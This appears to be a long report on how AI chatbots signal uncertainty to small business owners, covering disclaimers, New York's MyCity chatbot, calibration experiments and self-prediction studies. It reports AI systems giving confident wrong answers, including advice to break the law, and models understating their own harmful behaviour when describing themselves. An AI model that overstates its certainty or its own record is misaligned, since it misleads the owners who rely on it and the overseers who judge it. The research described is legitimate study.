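In the earlier example of 100 customer emails, ten drafts are wrong, so the odds that a draft is wrong are 10 to 90. If a warning appears on six of the ten wrong drafts and nine of the 90 right ones, the ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. The odds that a draft with a warning is wrong are then 60 to 90, a 40% chance. An owner who checks only the 15 drafts with warnings finds six of the ten errors.

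A blanket disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, appears on every draft, right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that a draft is wrong stay at 10 to 90. An owner with time to check 15 drafts has to pick them at random and will find one or two errors on average. The patchy hedging that Sadi and colleagues found in models' own answers is more informative, with a ratio of about 2.

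A blanket disclaimer can still improve decisions if it lowers trust that was too high. Suppose an owner believes 99% of the drafts are right and sends them unread. If only 90% are right, she loses £2.20 a draft. A disclaimer that lowers her estimate to 95% makes her check every draft, so she gains 80p a draft instead. But if 99% really are right, the same disclaimer costs her 60p a draft, because she was right to send them unread.

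A warning about language model errors changes the beliefs only of someone who hasn't already allowed for them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants already knew that language models make things up, and 68% said it had happened to them. Business owners' growing worry about accuracy suggests that most of them know it too.

A disclaimer could also be evidence that a vendor is careful, if only careful vendors used one. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks companies may be dropping medical disclaimers to win trust and increase use. If the less careful companies drop theirs first, an owner has some reason to prefer a tool that still has one.

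### What experiments on warnings found

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a typical disclaimer in a randomised controlled trial on clinical decisions and concluded, as their title puts it, that *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports an exploratory study in which 52 people each read about ten short passages of advice on money, health or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer influenced them, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for bold text and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences between placements were not statistically significant. Passages with no disclaimer averaged 3.12, so people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that was not there, which casts doubt on the measure. The study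 also didn't test whether participants could tell accurate passages from inaccurate ones.

In their comments, some of the study's participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. A few comments aren't enough to tell how common this reaction is, but if many users share it, a blanket disclaimer meant to make people doubt the answers could instead increase their trust.

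Todkar also suggests that people have stopped noticing the warnings, because in the passages about AI the top banner scored 3.11, against 3.12 for no disclaimer. That difference is too small to mean anything, and the survey took less than ten minutes. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same users for months and compare how often they check answers in the first week and the tenth. A notice that never changes probably becomes less effective over that time, but there is little direct evidence.

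*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) found that a warning made participants better at recognising hallucinated content without making them doubt genuine content. Even with the warning, they recognised only about 32% of the minor hallucinations and 57% of the major ones. A warning can help without identifying which item is wrong, because it can make people read more carefully and use what they already know. The benefit should therefore be larger when an owner reads about her own products than when she asks about employment law.

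People who doubt an answer also don't always check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on the chatbots that organisations offer to customers and staff, describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that researchers had seeded with plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and not read the task properly, and they sometimes accepted false information despite hesitating over it. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) concluded from the review that organisations can't assume a warning label will make users check.

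Cues that differ between right and wrong answers have worked better than blanket disclaimers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an invented model called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, which a blanket disclaimer can't do.

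Officials could also warn about particular kinds of question. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested an animation and a set of images meant to help Australian adults think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions. They separately measured people's intention to ask lower-risk and higher-risk questions. A trial for business owners should do the same, because a lesson that discouraged asking for slogans as much as asking about dismissal law would be no better than a blanket disclaimer.

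### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about operating there. The city promised "actionable and trusted information" (Allen, Reuters, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*).

In March 2024, the newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY showed that some answers from New York City's MyCity chatbot would have led business owners to break the law. According to the chatbot, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also got the minimum wage wrong.

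Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot's answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, according to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city added a warning to the chatbot's page, quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), that asked owners to double-check everything and not to use the answers "as legal or professional advice". Officials also improved some answers and seem to have limited the chatbot to fewer kinds of questions. By early 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it, and a notice warned that it "may occasionally produce inaccurate or incomplete content".

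The warning defeated most of the chatbot's purpose, because an owner who has to look up each answer on the city's website might as well start there. She also has less reason to doubt a city's own tool on the city's own rules than a general chatbot, and the tribunal in the Air Canada case saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. She can't tell from the word "occasionally" how often to expect errors. The reporters' test can't be used to estimate the error rate either, since they chose their questions to look for trouble. Narrowing the questions was probably more useful than the warning, because it could remove some wrong answers, while the warning appeared next to right and wrong answers alike.

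Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and suggested cutting it to save money. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, with a message saying its "beta test has ended". It had stayed online for almost two years after the newsrooms exposed its errors.

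Other governments still see a need for such tools. The Department for Business and Trade's *Launching the export support chatbot* (2025) announced a British one, after research with small firms found that owners struggled to find clear answers in official guidance. *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* requires British officials who offer a chatbot to make sure that its information is accurate, that users know its answers "might not be accurate", and that users know how to reach a person. The warning amounts to a compulsory blanket disclaimer. Knowing how to reach a person is more useful to an owner, because she can then ask about an answer she doubts.

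### The case for cautious guidance

Officials writing for all small firms can't know which tool each reader has. In the email example, always checking wastes 60p a draft if the tool is right 99% of the time and saves £3 a draft if it is right 90% of the time. Advice to always check therefore saves money on average unless at least five in six readers have the more accurate tool. Caution is a reasonable default where a mistake costs much more than a correct answer saves.

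The firm also has to answer for the mistake. The Australian business page says a firm is "responsible for everything your AI tools do", and the Air Canada decision supports that view. For software that a firm has bought, the SBA instead says the creators are "responsible for their product's use of AI". An owner might have a claim against her supplier, but a customer who received a wrong price will probably still complain to her, so the SBA's advice isn't cautious enough.

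Error rates also go out of date. The Northern Ireland page still lists Bard, a name Google dropped for its chatbot in 2024, among the best-known tools, and an error rate from the same period would be just as outdated. Claims without numbers can go out of date too. The National AI Centre's *Myths and limitations*, which cites data from late 2025, states without qualification that AI "doesn't have reliable reasoning", but the mathematical results in the tests by Kelly and colleagues already make that look out of date.

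Some experienced users are cautious too. Dave Sellick, an accountant who works with around 50 firms, told the parliamentary Business and Trade Committee in June 2026 that he was among his industry's heaviest users of AI and also one of its "biggest sceptics" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He said he encourages clients to use chatbots as assistants and to have AI write software for them, but sees serious risk in letting it run a firm's finances from start to finish. He acknowledged that he might be biased, since he didn't want AI to replace his profession. His advice is still more useful than most of the official guides, because an owner can tell which jobs it covers.

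### The cost of too much caution

Suppose an owner uses a chatbot to tidy up notes that only she will read. A good result saves her £2, a bad one wastes 50p and a careful check costs £1. If the tool is right 90% of the time, she gains an average of £1.75 per use without checking and 80p with checking. Advice to always check would take away more than half the benefit, and it might persuade her that the tool isn't worth the trouble.

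*The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that under-reliance can do as much harm as over-reliance, although researchers have studied it less. At the committee hearing, Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) gave public contracts as an example of under-use, since only about one in five firms that bid for them uses AI to do so. He also said that worries about using AI securely, ethically and responsibly held back 27% of small firms. One fashion business abandoned a plan to design T-shirts with AI because it couldn't work out who would own the designs. The owner needed an answer to that question, and a general warning about intellectual property would have made her more worried.

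Australian data suggest that general advice neither reassures wary businesses nor gets those using AI to check its output. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports a monthly survey of at least 400 SMEs. Around 65% of those not adopting AI said they distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep human control, and 19% said they didn't know how to use it. Only about half of the firms using AI checked its output before it affected customers, although nearly every guide recommends checking. The survey can't show whether official warnings discouraged the non-adopters, and wanting to keep control isn't the same as thinking that AI is inaccurate.

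Advice about procedures can also displace advice about particular tasks. The National AI Centre's guide lists 13 "getting started" actions, including writing an AI policy, keeping a register of AI systems and giving people a way to challenge AI decisions. Only three of the 13 (asking the vendor for proof, testing the tool and monitoring it) would help an owner learn how often the tool is right. Nobody seems to have measured whether long lists like this make owners skip the useful parts, but a sole trader with only an hour to spare may well spend it writing the policy instead of testing the tool.

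Small firms want help from officials. According to Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government's AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*, 34% told the FSB that better guidance on using AI would encourage them to adopt it. The FSB has asked the government for a certification scheme, vouchers, training and standard information sheets for AI models. The sheets would cover how providers use a firm's data and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The FSB did not list error rates among the sheets' contents.

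A tax authority could measure how often chatbots get tax questions wrong. It already knows the correct answers to the questions small firms ask most, so it could ask each popular chatbot 500 of those questions and publish the results by topic, with the date and model name. If a chatbot got 95% right, the margin of error on its overall score would be about two percentage points. The authority could repeat the test whenever a vendor released a new version. Some people would still quote old results, as a law library did with the 2024 figures for legal research tools. But an owner with a question about sales tax could see how often a chatbot gets sales tax wrong, which she can't learn from a general warning.

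## How a model can show how sure it is

A model could mark the answers that are likely to be wrong instead of putting the same disclaimer under every answer. Suppose an owner asks a chatbot whether a customer can cancel an online order after two weeks. To warn her about a bad answer, the model needs some internal signal that is weaker when the answer is wrong. The wording then has to reflect that signal, and the owner has to read the wording correctly and act on it.

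Readers don't get all the information in a model's internal confidence. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers separated right answers from wrong ones much less accurately than the models' internal confidence did, and still somewhat less accurately when the wording matched that confidence.

### The signal inside the model

The simplest signal is the probability that the model gave to the word it picked. The second stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, damages this signal. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after this stage. On multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average but raised the calibration error by 13. Putting the questions in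 a chat format, which is how the public uses these models, raised the calibration error by almost 3 more.

Researchers can sometimes get a better signal by asking the model a separate question about its answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person sees the finished pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place, but only the AI sees the pieces. The AI's moves had an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. When the researchers instead asked for a separate estimate of how likely each candidate piece was to be the intended one, the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15. That estimate had an AUC of 0.65, so it was useful but well short of reliable.

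Reported doubt also failed to reveal a common kind of mistake. When instructions became vaguer, the three OpenAI models in the study (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5) reported more doubt, as they should. When the set contained pieces that could be confused with the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but reported doubt barely changed. Similarly, a shop owner might tell an agent to refund Mr Smith when the customer list has two Mr Smiths. The agent may pick the wrong one with no sign of doubt, because the instruction itself didn't look vague.

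Models also asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, depending on the model, and usually went ahead even when they reported the most doubt. Their wording showed little of their doubt either. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from factual questions, models hedged 27% of their wrong answers, hardly more than the 22% they hedged when the questions were complete.

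### Confidence as a percentage

An owner can ask a chatbot how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked this of 11 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They used six sets of questions, covering trivia, science, law-school logic puzzles, reading comprehension, spotting false answers and predicting how long people live. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

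That nine-point gap is an average over very different questions, and accuracy stayed below 57% on two of the six sets whatever the model did. The models were far too confident on the logic puzzles, while all except the smallest were underconfident on the science and reading questions, which they mostly got right.

The lifespan questions show this most clearly, because the researchers could make them harder or easier without changing the subject. A model received a person's sex and current age, guessed their age at death, and stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real chance from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% on average, but the real chance was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated about 80%, but the real chance was 92%. The models were more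 confident when the question was easier, but their confidence changed less than the real chance did.

Models that reason at length before answering judged their own certainty much better than ordinary chat models. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the chat models, and their calibration error was 0.04 instead of 0.15. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so owners who pay for a current reasoning model probably get percentages at least this good on similar problems. The ordinary models nearly always gave a multiple of five, and some never gave anything else. Michael and colleagues excluded 54 replies in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of giving a number, because they had no rule for scoring them.

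The percentage also depends on who seems to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question with one of the four possible answers, placed either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were surer when the answer appeared as their own, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the researchers asked. The effect was nearly absent in the larger Llama model under two of the three ways of asking, and as large as 46 points in the larger Qwen model.

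An owner who asks "are you sure?" right after an answer is therefore asking in the least favourable way. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the answer as the user's own text before asking for a rating, which reduced overconfidence without retraining the model. Their test somewhat overstates the benefit, because three of the four options on every question were wrong, so anything that lowered all the ratings would have improved calibration. On work that the model mostly gets right, the same method could make it rate its answers too low.

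### Percentages that carry no information

A model can be overconfident and still useful if it gives higher confidence ratings to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Brianne Lee (2026) tested whether six models did this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The models had to match each answer to its writer's age and rate their confidence in each match from 0 to 100.

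| Model | Right, with no background given | Average confidence | Link between confidence and being right, across all versions of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | Weakly positive |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | Negative |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | None detectable |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | Negative |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | Negative |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | None detectable |

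Random matching would get a third right. For five of the six models, the confidence rating didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. For three of those five, wrong answers tended to get higher ratings than right ones, so an owner who checked only the low-confidence answers would have checked the ones more likely to be right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its ratings didn't separate its good matches from its bad ones. Anna had the same problem with her emails in the earlier example.

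Lee warns against generalising from three texts on one topic, and the choice of texts explains much of the result. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, careful style that reads like an adult's, which made a wrong match look convincing and also made the model surer of it. Few business questions mislead in this way. A stated percentage may do the most harm on those that do, such as a question about a tax rule with an exception that most people have never heard of.

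A thoughtful apology doesn't show that a model judges well, either. After each round, Lee revealed the right matches and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4's explanations mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 cases, far more than any other model's, although it was the least accurate and the most confident of the six.

### Why training rewards a guess

Part of the problem is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises a model's expected score. On a 100-question test, a model that can answer 70 questions and has a one-in-five chance on each of the others gets 70 points if it declines those 30 and, on average, 76 if it guesses.

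Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave some, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because these benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

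The remedy they propose is to pick a confidence threshold, t, and take away t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. If t is 0.75, each error loses 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. On the 100-question test, the model that guessed would now lose 72 points for its 24 wrong answers and score 4, while the model that declined would still score 70.

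For an owner, the penalty is the cost of an error divided by the gain from a right answer. In the customer email example, an error costs £40 and a right answer gains £2, so the penalty would be 20 points. Some exams already deduct points for wrong answers, including entrance tests in India and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

Kalai and colleagues want each benchmark question to include a confidence threshold, because otherwise a model can't tell whether it should guess when unsure. An owner could do the same by telling her chatbot to answer only if it is more than 95% sure. Whether that works depends on the model's internal signal of how sure it is. The chatbot that gave Kalai three different wrong birthdays had been told to answer only if it knew.

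Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which pushes the models to sound sure. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how the scoring software that developers build from these ratings inherits this preference, so models learn to sound sure because doing so earns a high score.

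### How often models decline

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how often they admit that they don't know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, running at maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October results were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

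The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which an owner could easily mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. It leaves out every question the model got right. A model that answered 97 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the other three would give about two wrong answers, the same number as a model that answered 50 correctly and guessed on 4% of the rest.

A model that declines more often may also answer fewer questions. The guessing rates in the table below are real, but the numbers of right answers are invented. A right answer is worth £2, as before, and declining costs nothing.

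| Out of 100 factual questions | Guesses on 59% of those it can't answer | Guesses on 4% of those it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | 18 | 2 |
| Declined | 12 | 48 |
| Result if an error costs £40 | −£580 | +£20 |
| Result if an error costs 50p | +£131 | +£99 |

The cautious model is much better for delivery dates and prices, while the bolder one is better for ideas that the owner will skim and mostly discard. To choose which to buy, she needs to know how many questions each model gets right as well as how often it guesses.

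A model that seldom guesses on factual questions may still guess in other work. In the Google study of questions that people find easy, most errors involved pictures, and Google's own models seldom expressed doubt on the questions they failed. A model can decline to name an obscure historical figure and still miscount the boxes in a stockroom photograph without expressing doubt.

### What readers do with a hedge

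Small changes in wording have large effects on whether people use an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began in different ways:

| How the answer began | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
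| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements for each phrase, so differences of about ten points mean little. But people treated "most likely" and "I am sure" alike, which would surprise a developer who meant "most likely" as a caution. Nearly everyone also rejected an answer that began "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's", although an honest model could say "I'm not 100% sure" about almost anything.

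People need a reason to rely on an answer or reject it, and in real use that reason is usually the consequences of being wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran the most informative experiment on how hedging affects this reliance. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer unaided. Participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One group saw answers with no hedges. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers assigned hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so the results show the effect of the wording alone.

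| What participants saw | Got it right when the AI was right | Got it right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the web | 78% | 65% |
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92% | 44% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 52% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 33% |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 48% |

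With a first-person hedge, people avoided about 8 wrong answers in every 100 but lost about 3 right ones. With an impersonal hedge, they avoided 15 but lost 12. People who saw a first-person hedge searched the web more often, 34% of the time compared with 23%. On questions the AI got wrong, people without any AI were right 65% of the time, and no hedge brought people who used the AI to that level.

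Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a design guide that draws on this experiment, recommends the first-person form and advises developers to test it with their own users, because such measures can backfire. The evidence for the first-person form is mixed. Across the whole session, only the first-person group was significantly more accurate than the group that saw no hedges (73% against 64%). But for individual answers, the impersonal hedge changed people's minds more, for better and for worse. With roughly 100 people in each group, the difference between the two forms could easily be due to chance.

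Hedging an answer makes readers more accurate only if the answer has less than about a 73% chance of being right, based on the figures for first-person hedges. Half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, so even hedges placed at random helped. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same random hedges would make readers slightly less accurate.

The threshold for hedging depends on how much mistakes cost. If a wrong answer costs £40 and rejecting a right one costs £2, then on the same figures a hedge is worthwhile for any answer up to 98% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs only 50p, the threshold drops to 40%. Mistakes in contracts usually cost more than mistakes in slogans, so a model that uses one threshold for every question will hedge too little on contracts or too much on slogans.

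### Doubt in the right place

Poelitz and colleagues tested how much a well-placed hedge could help people spot an AI's mistakes. They showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle game and asked whether the AI had placed the piece the instruction meant. People who saw only the AI's usual message, and not the board, accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell wrong moves from right ones (an AUC of 0.50). Another group, who saw a precise description of the piece plus a hedge on moves the researchers knew to be wrong, accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

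Real models don't know for certain which of their answers are wrong. When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own reported doubt, which was barely better than chance at picking out errors, people trusted the hedges but made no better decisions, and in some respects did worse. A precise description is safer than a misplaced hedge because the reader can compare it with what she wanted. "I have refunded John Smith of Leeds" would let the owner spot a refund to the wrong customer even if the agent showed no doubt.

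Marking uncertainty in finer detail doesn't necessarily help readers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that varied how specifically uncertainty was marked within an answer. Marking it on individual words made people agree with the AI more, but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Marking it on the relations between pieces of information made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead. Readers may assume that the unmarked parts have been checked.

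Percentages are less vague than words, but people interpret them differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how much of it came from the source. One assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. An owner who thinks "85%" means that the AI has verified the answer will check it less than one who expects 15 wrong answers in every 100.

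In the same project, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The confidence indicators had little effect. People rated an answer marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and one marked as low confidence at 3.62. A warning with such a small effect won't stop many people from using a bad answer. However, these people had nothing at stake and saw only one answer. An owner who had learned over months that low-confidence answers really were worse might take the indicators more seriously.

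### Hedging too much

A model that hedges nearly everything can't be accused of overconfidence, but it is of little use. Suppose again that 10 of 100 customer emails are wrong, that a check costs £1, and that the owner checks whatever the model hedges. If it hedges 20 drafts, including nine of the bad ones, she gains £120, the same as Ben did with his own hunches. If it hedges 60 drafts, including the same nine, she gains £80, exactly what she would have gained by ignoring the hedges and checking everything. The 40 extra hedges identify no more bad drafts and make each hedge less informative, until hedging becomes another blanket disclaimer.

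Owners will probably encounter underconfidence more often as models improve. Michael and colleagues found that models were underconfident on the questions they were best at, and most routine office work is of that kind. In Lee's test, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the texts correctly with a stated confidence of 67%. An owner who believed that rating would check, or abandon, work that was nearly always right.

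Hedging too often can also teach people to ignore hedges. If 51 of 60 hedged drafts turn out fine, the owner has some reason not to check the next one. When the model hedges only 20 drafts, nearly half of them are bad, so she would be less likely to skip the check.

### Whether users want to hear doubt

Developers have a commercial reason not to train models to hedge, since people seem to prefer an assistant that sounds sure. The evidence for this is fairly good. Raters favour confident answers, and Kim and colleagues found that people who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use the system again than people who saw none, scoring 2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale. One person who saw the hedges complained that the system was "very non-committal".

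How much people want to use a system is a poor guide to whether it helps them. Participants who never saw a hedge were keener to use the system than those who saw first-person hedges, yet they got 64% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people without any AI. Impersonal hedges didn't reduce people's wish to use the system (3.36), so expressing doubt need not put users off if the wording is right.

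Trust also changes once people learn whether the chatbot was right. Among participants in Warren and colleagues' study who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale after they learned the chatbot had been wrong, and rose by about half a point after they learned it had been right. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference. The researchers conclude that people judge a confident error especially harshly, though trust in a confident answer also has further to fall. One interviewee said that if a highly confident answer proved wrong, "I would probably not use AI again."

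Raters, though, usually compare answers before they learn which is correct, and owners often never find out, especially on subjects they don't know. On those subjects, the confident chatbot will seem better as long as nothing goes wrong, so the vendor has the least reason to make its model indicate uncertainty where the owner most needs it.

Some developers have released models that express uncertainty more often. Lee compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later. Average confidence fell from 86% to 64% while accuracy rose from 25% to 63%, and the newer model sometimes refused to guess a writer's age, which the older one never did. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed on more than half of the factual questions it couldn't answer, so owners can't assume that each new version will be better at expressing uncertainty than the last.

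## How a model can help an owner judge a whole task

An owner has to decide whether to give a chatbot a job before she has seen any of its answers. She may well ask the chatbot itself whether she can trust it with her VAT return, her allergen labels or her replies to customers. A plain yes or no is usually wrong, because a model does some parts of most jobs well and others badly.

### Three answers to one question

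Suppose the owner of a British café asks whether a chatbot can prepare her quarterly VAT return. It might reply that it can do so accurately if she uploads her records, or that AI can make mistakes and she should consult a professional.

Or the chatbot might go through the job step by step. Copying amounts from printed invoices should go well, though photographs of crumpled receipts are riskier. Most mistakes will probably come from choosing the VAT rate, because a cold takeaway sandwich carries no VAT but a toasted one carries 20%, and her till may record both as "sandwich". She should use a spreadsheet for the adding up. Before relying on any of this, she should try the chatbot on a past quarter that her accountant has checked.

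To compare the three, suppose the return has 200 lines. The chatbot gets 0.5% of the 180 routine lines wrong and 30% of the 20 unusual ones, about seven errors in total. Checking a line takes a minute, worth 30p, and a missed error costs £30 to fix.

| The chatbot's answer | What the owner does | Errors left | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do the return accurately | Files it unread | 7 | £207 |
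| AI can make mistakes | Checks every line | 0 | £60 |
| AI can make mistakes | Ignores the warning | 7 | £207 |
| Unusual items are the weak part | Checks those 20 lines | 1 | £33 |

The detailed answer is the cheapest only if the chatbot has correctly identified the weak part. If it sent the owner to 20 routine lines instead, she would still file about seven errors and feel more confident in the filing.

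The advice to use a spreadsheet is good whatever the chatbot knows about itself. Dave Sellick, the accountant with around 50 client firms, told the Business and Trade Committee that generative AI "creates plausible answers" rather than correct ones, whereas ordinary software gives the same result every time.

### What a model knows about its own abilities

Before a model starts a task, researchers can ask it how likely it is to succeed, then see whether it does. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this with 1,140 programming tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They turned off the models' extended reasoning, because otherwise a model might solve the task before giving its estimate. On average, every model's estimates were higher than its success rate. Most models were better than chance at predicting which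 tasks they could do, but more capable models were not generally better at this. The exception was the Claude family, where each more capable model was better than the last.

The researchers then offered each model a series of nine paid jobs, with $1 for success and a $1 penalty for failure. They picked the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, and one that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn about 50 cents per job offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made roughly nothing. Sonnet hardly got better at telling which jobs it could do. It already had some ability to tell, but a model that accepts nearly every job gains little from that ability.

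Barkan and colleagues had ten models work through longer tasks and re-estimate their chances of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. If an owner asks an agent how it is getting on when it is halfway through her accounts, a more confident reply may not mean that the work is going better.

Newer models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, which judged itself most accurately, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. The small model Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41 points. A cheap product that runs on a small model may be the worst one to ask about its own limits. But these tasks were technical, and models have often underrated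 themselves on easy questions, so it is uncertain whether they would be overconfident or underconfident on routine office work.

A model's general description of itself, as distinct from its estimate for one task, may be out of date because its training text describes earlier models. It might repeat that chatbots are bad at arithmetic long after that stopped being true. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters. Outdated text would mostly make improving models underrate themselves, so it can't explain the overconfidence on technical tasks.

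There is better evidence that these descriptions aren't specific to the model giving them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models and model versions behaved in nine kinds of test, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own results. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, which is practically none. Seeing the exact questions raised it to 0.24, but the correlation was just as high, at 0.28, when the models were asked to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" instead of their own.

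One of the nine tests is close to the owner's question, because it measured which subjects a model is good at. Here are the correlations with the model's actual results:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's view of itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| The model's view of itself, after seeing the questions | 0.43 |
| The average results of other models | 0.83 |

Models largely agree on which subjects are hard, so an owner would learn more from how other models did at VAT than from asking her own. Blandfort and Pawar found that models understated harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points more when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general. She could instead ask what AI tools usually get wrong on a café's VAT return, which takes no extra effort and may get a more candid answer.

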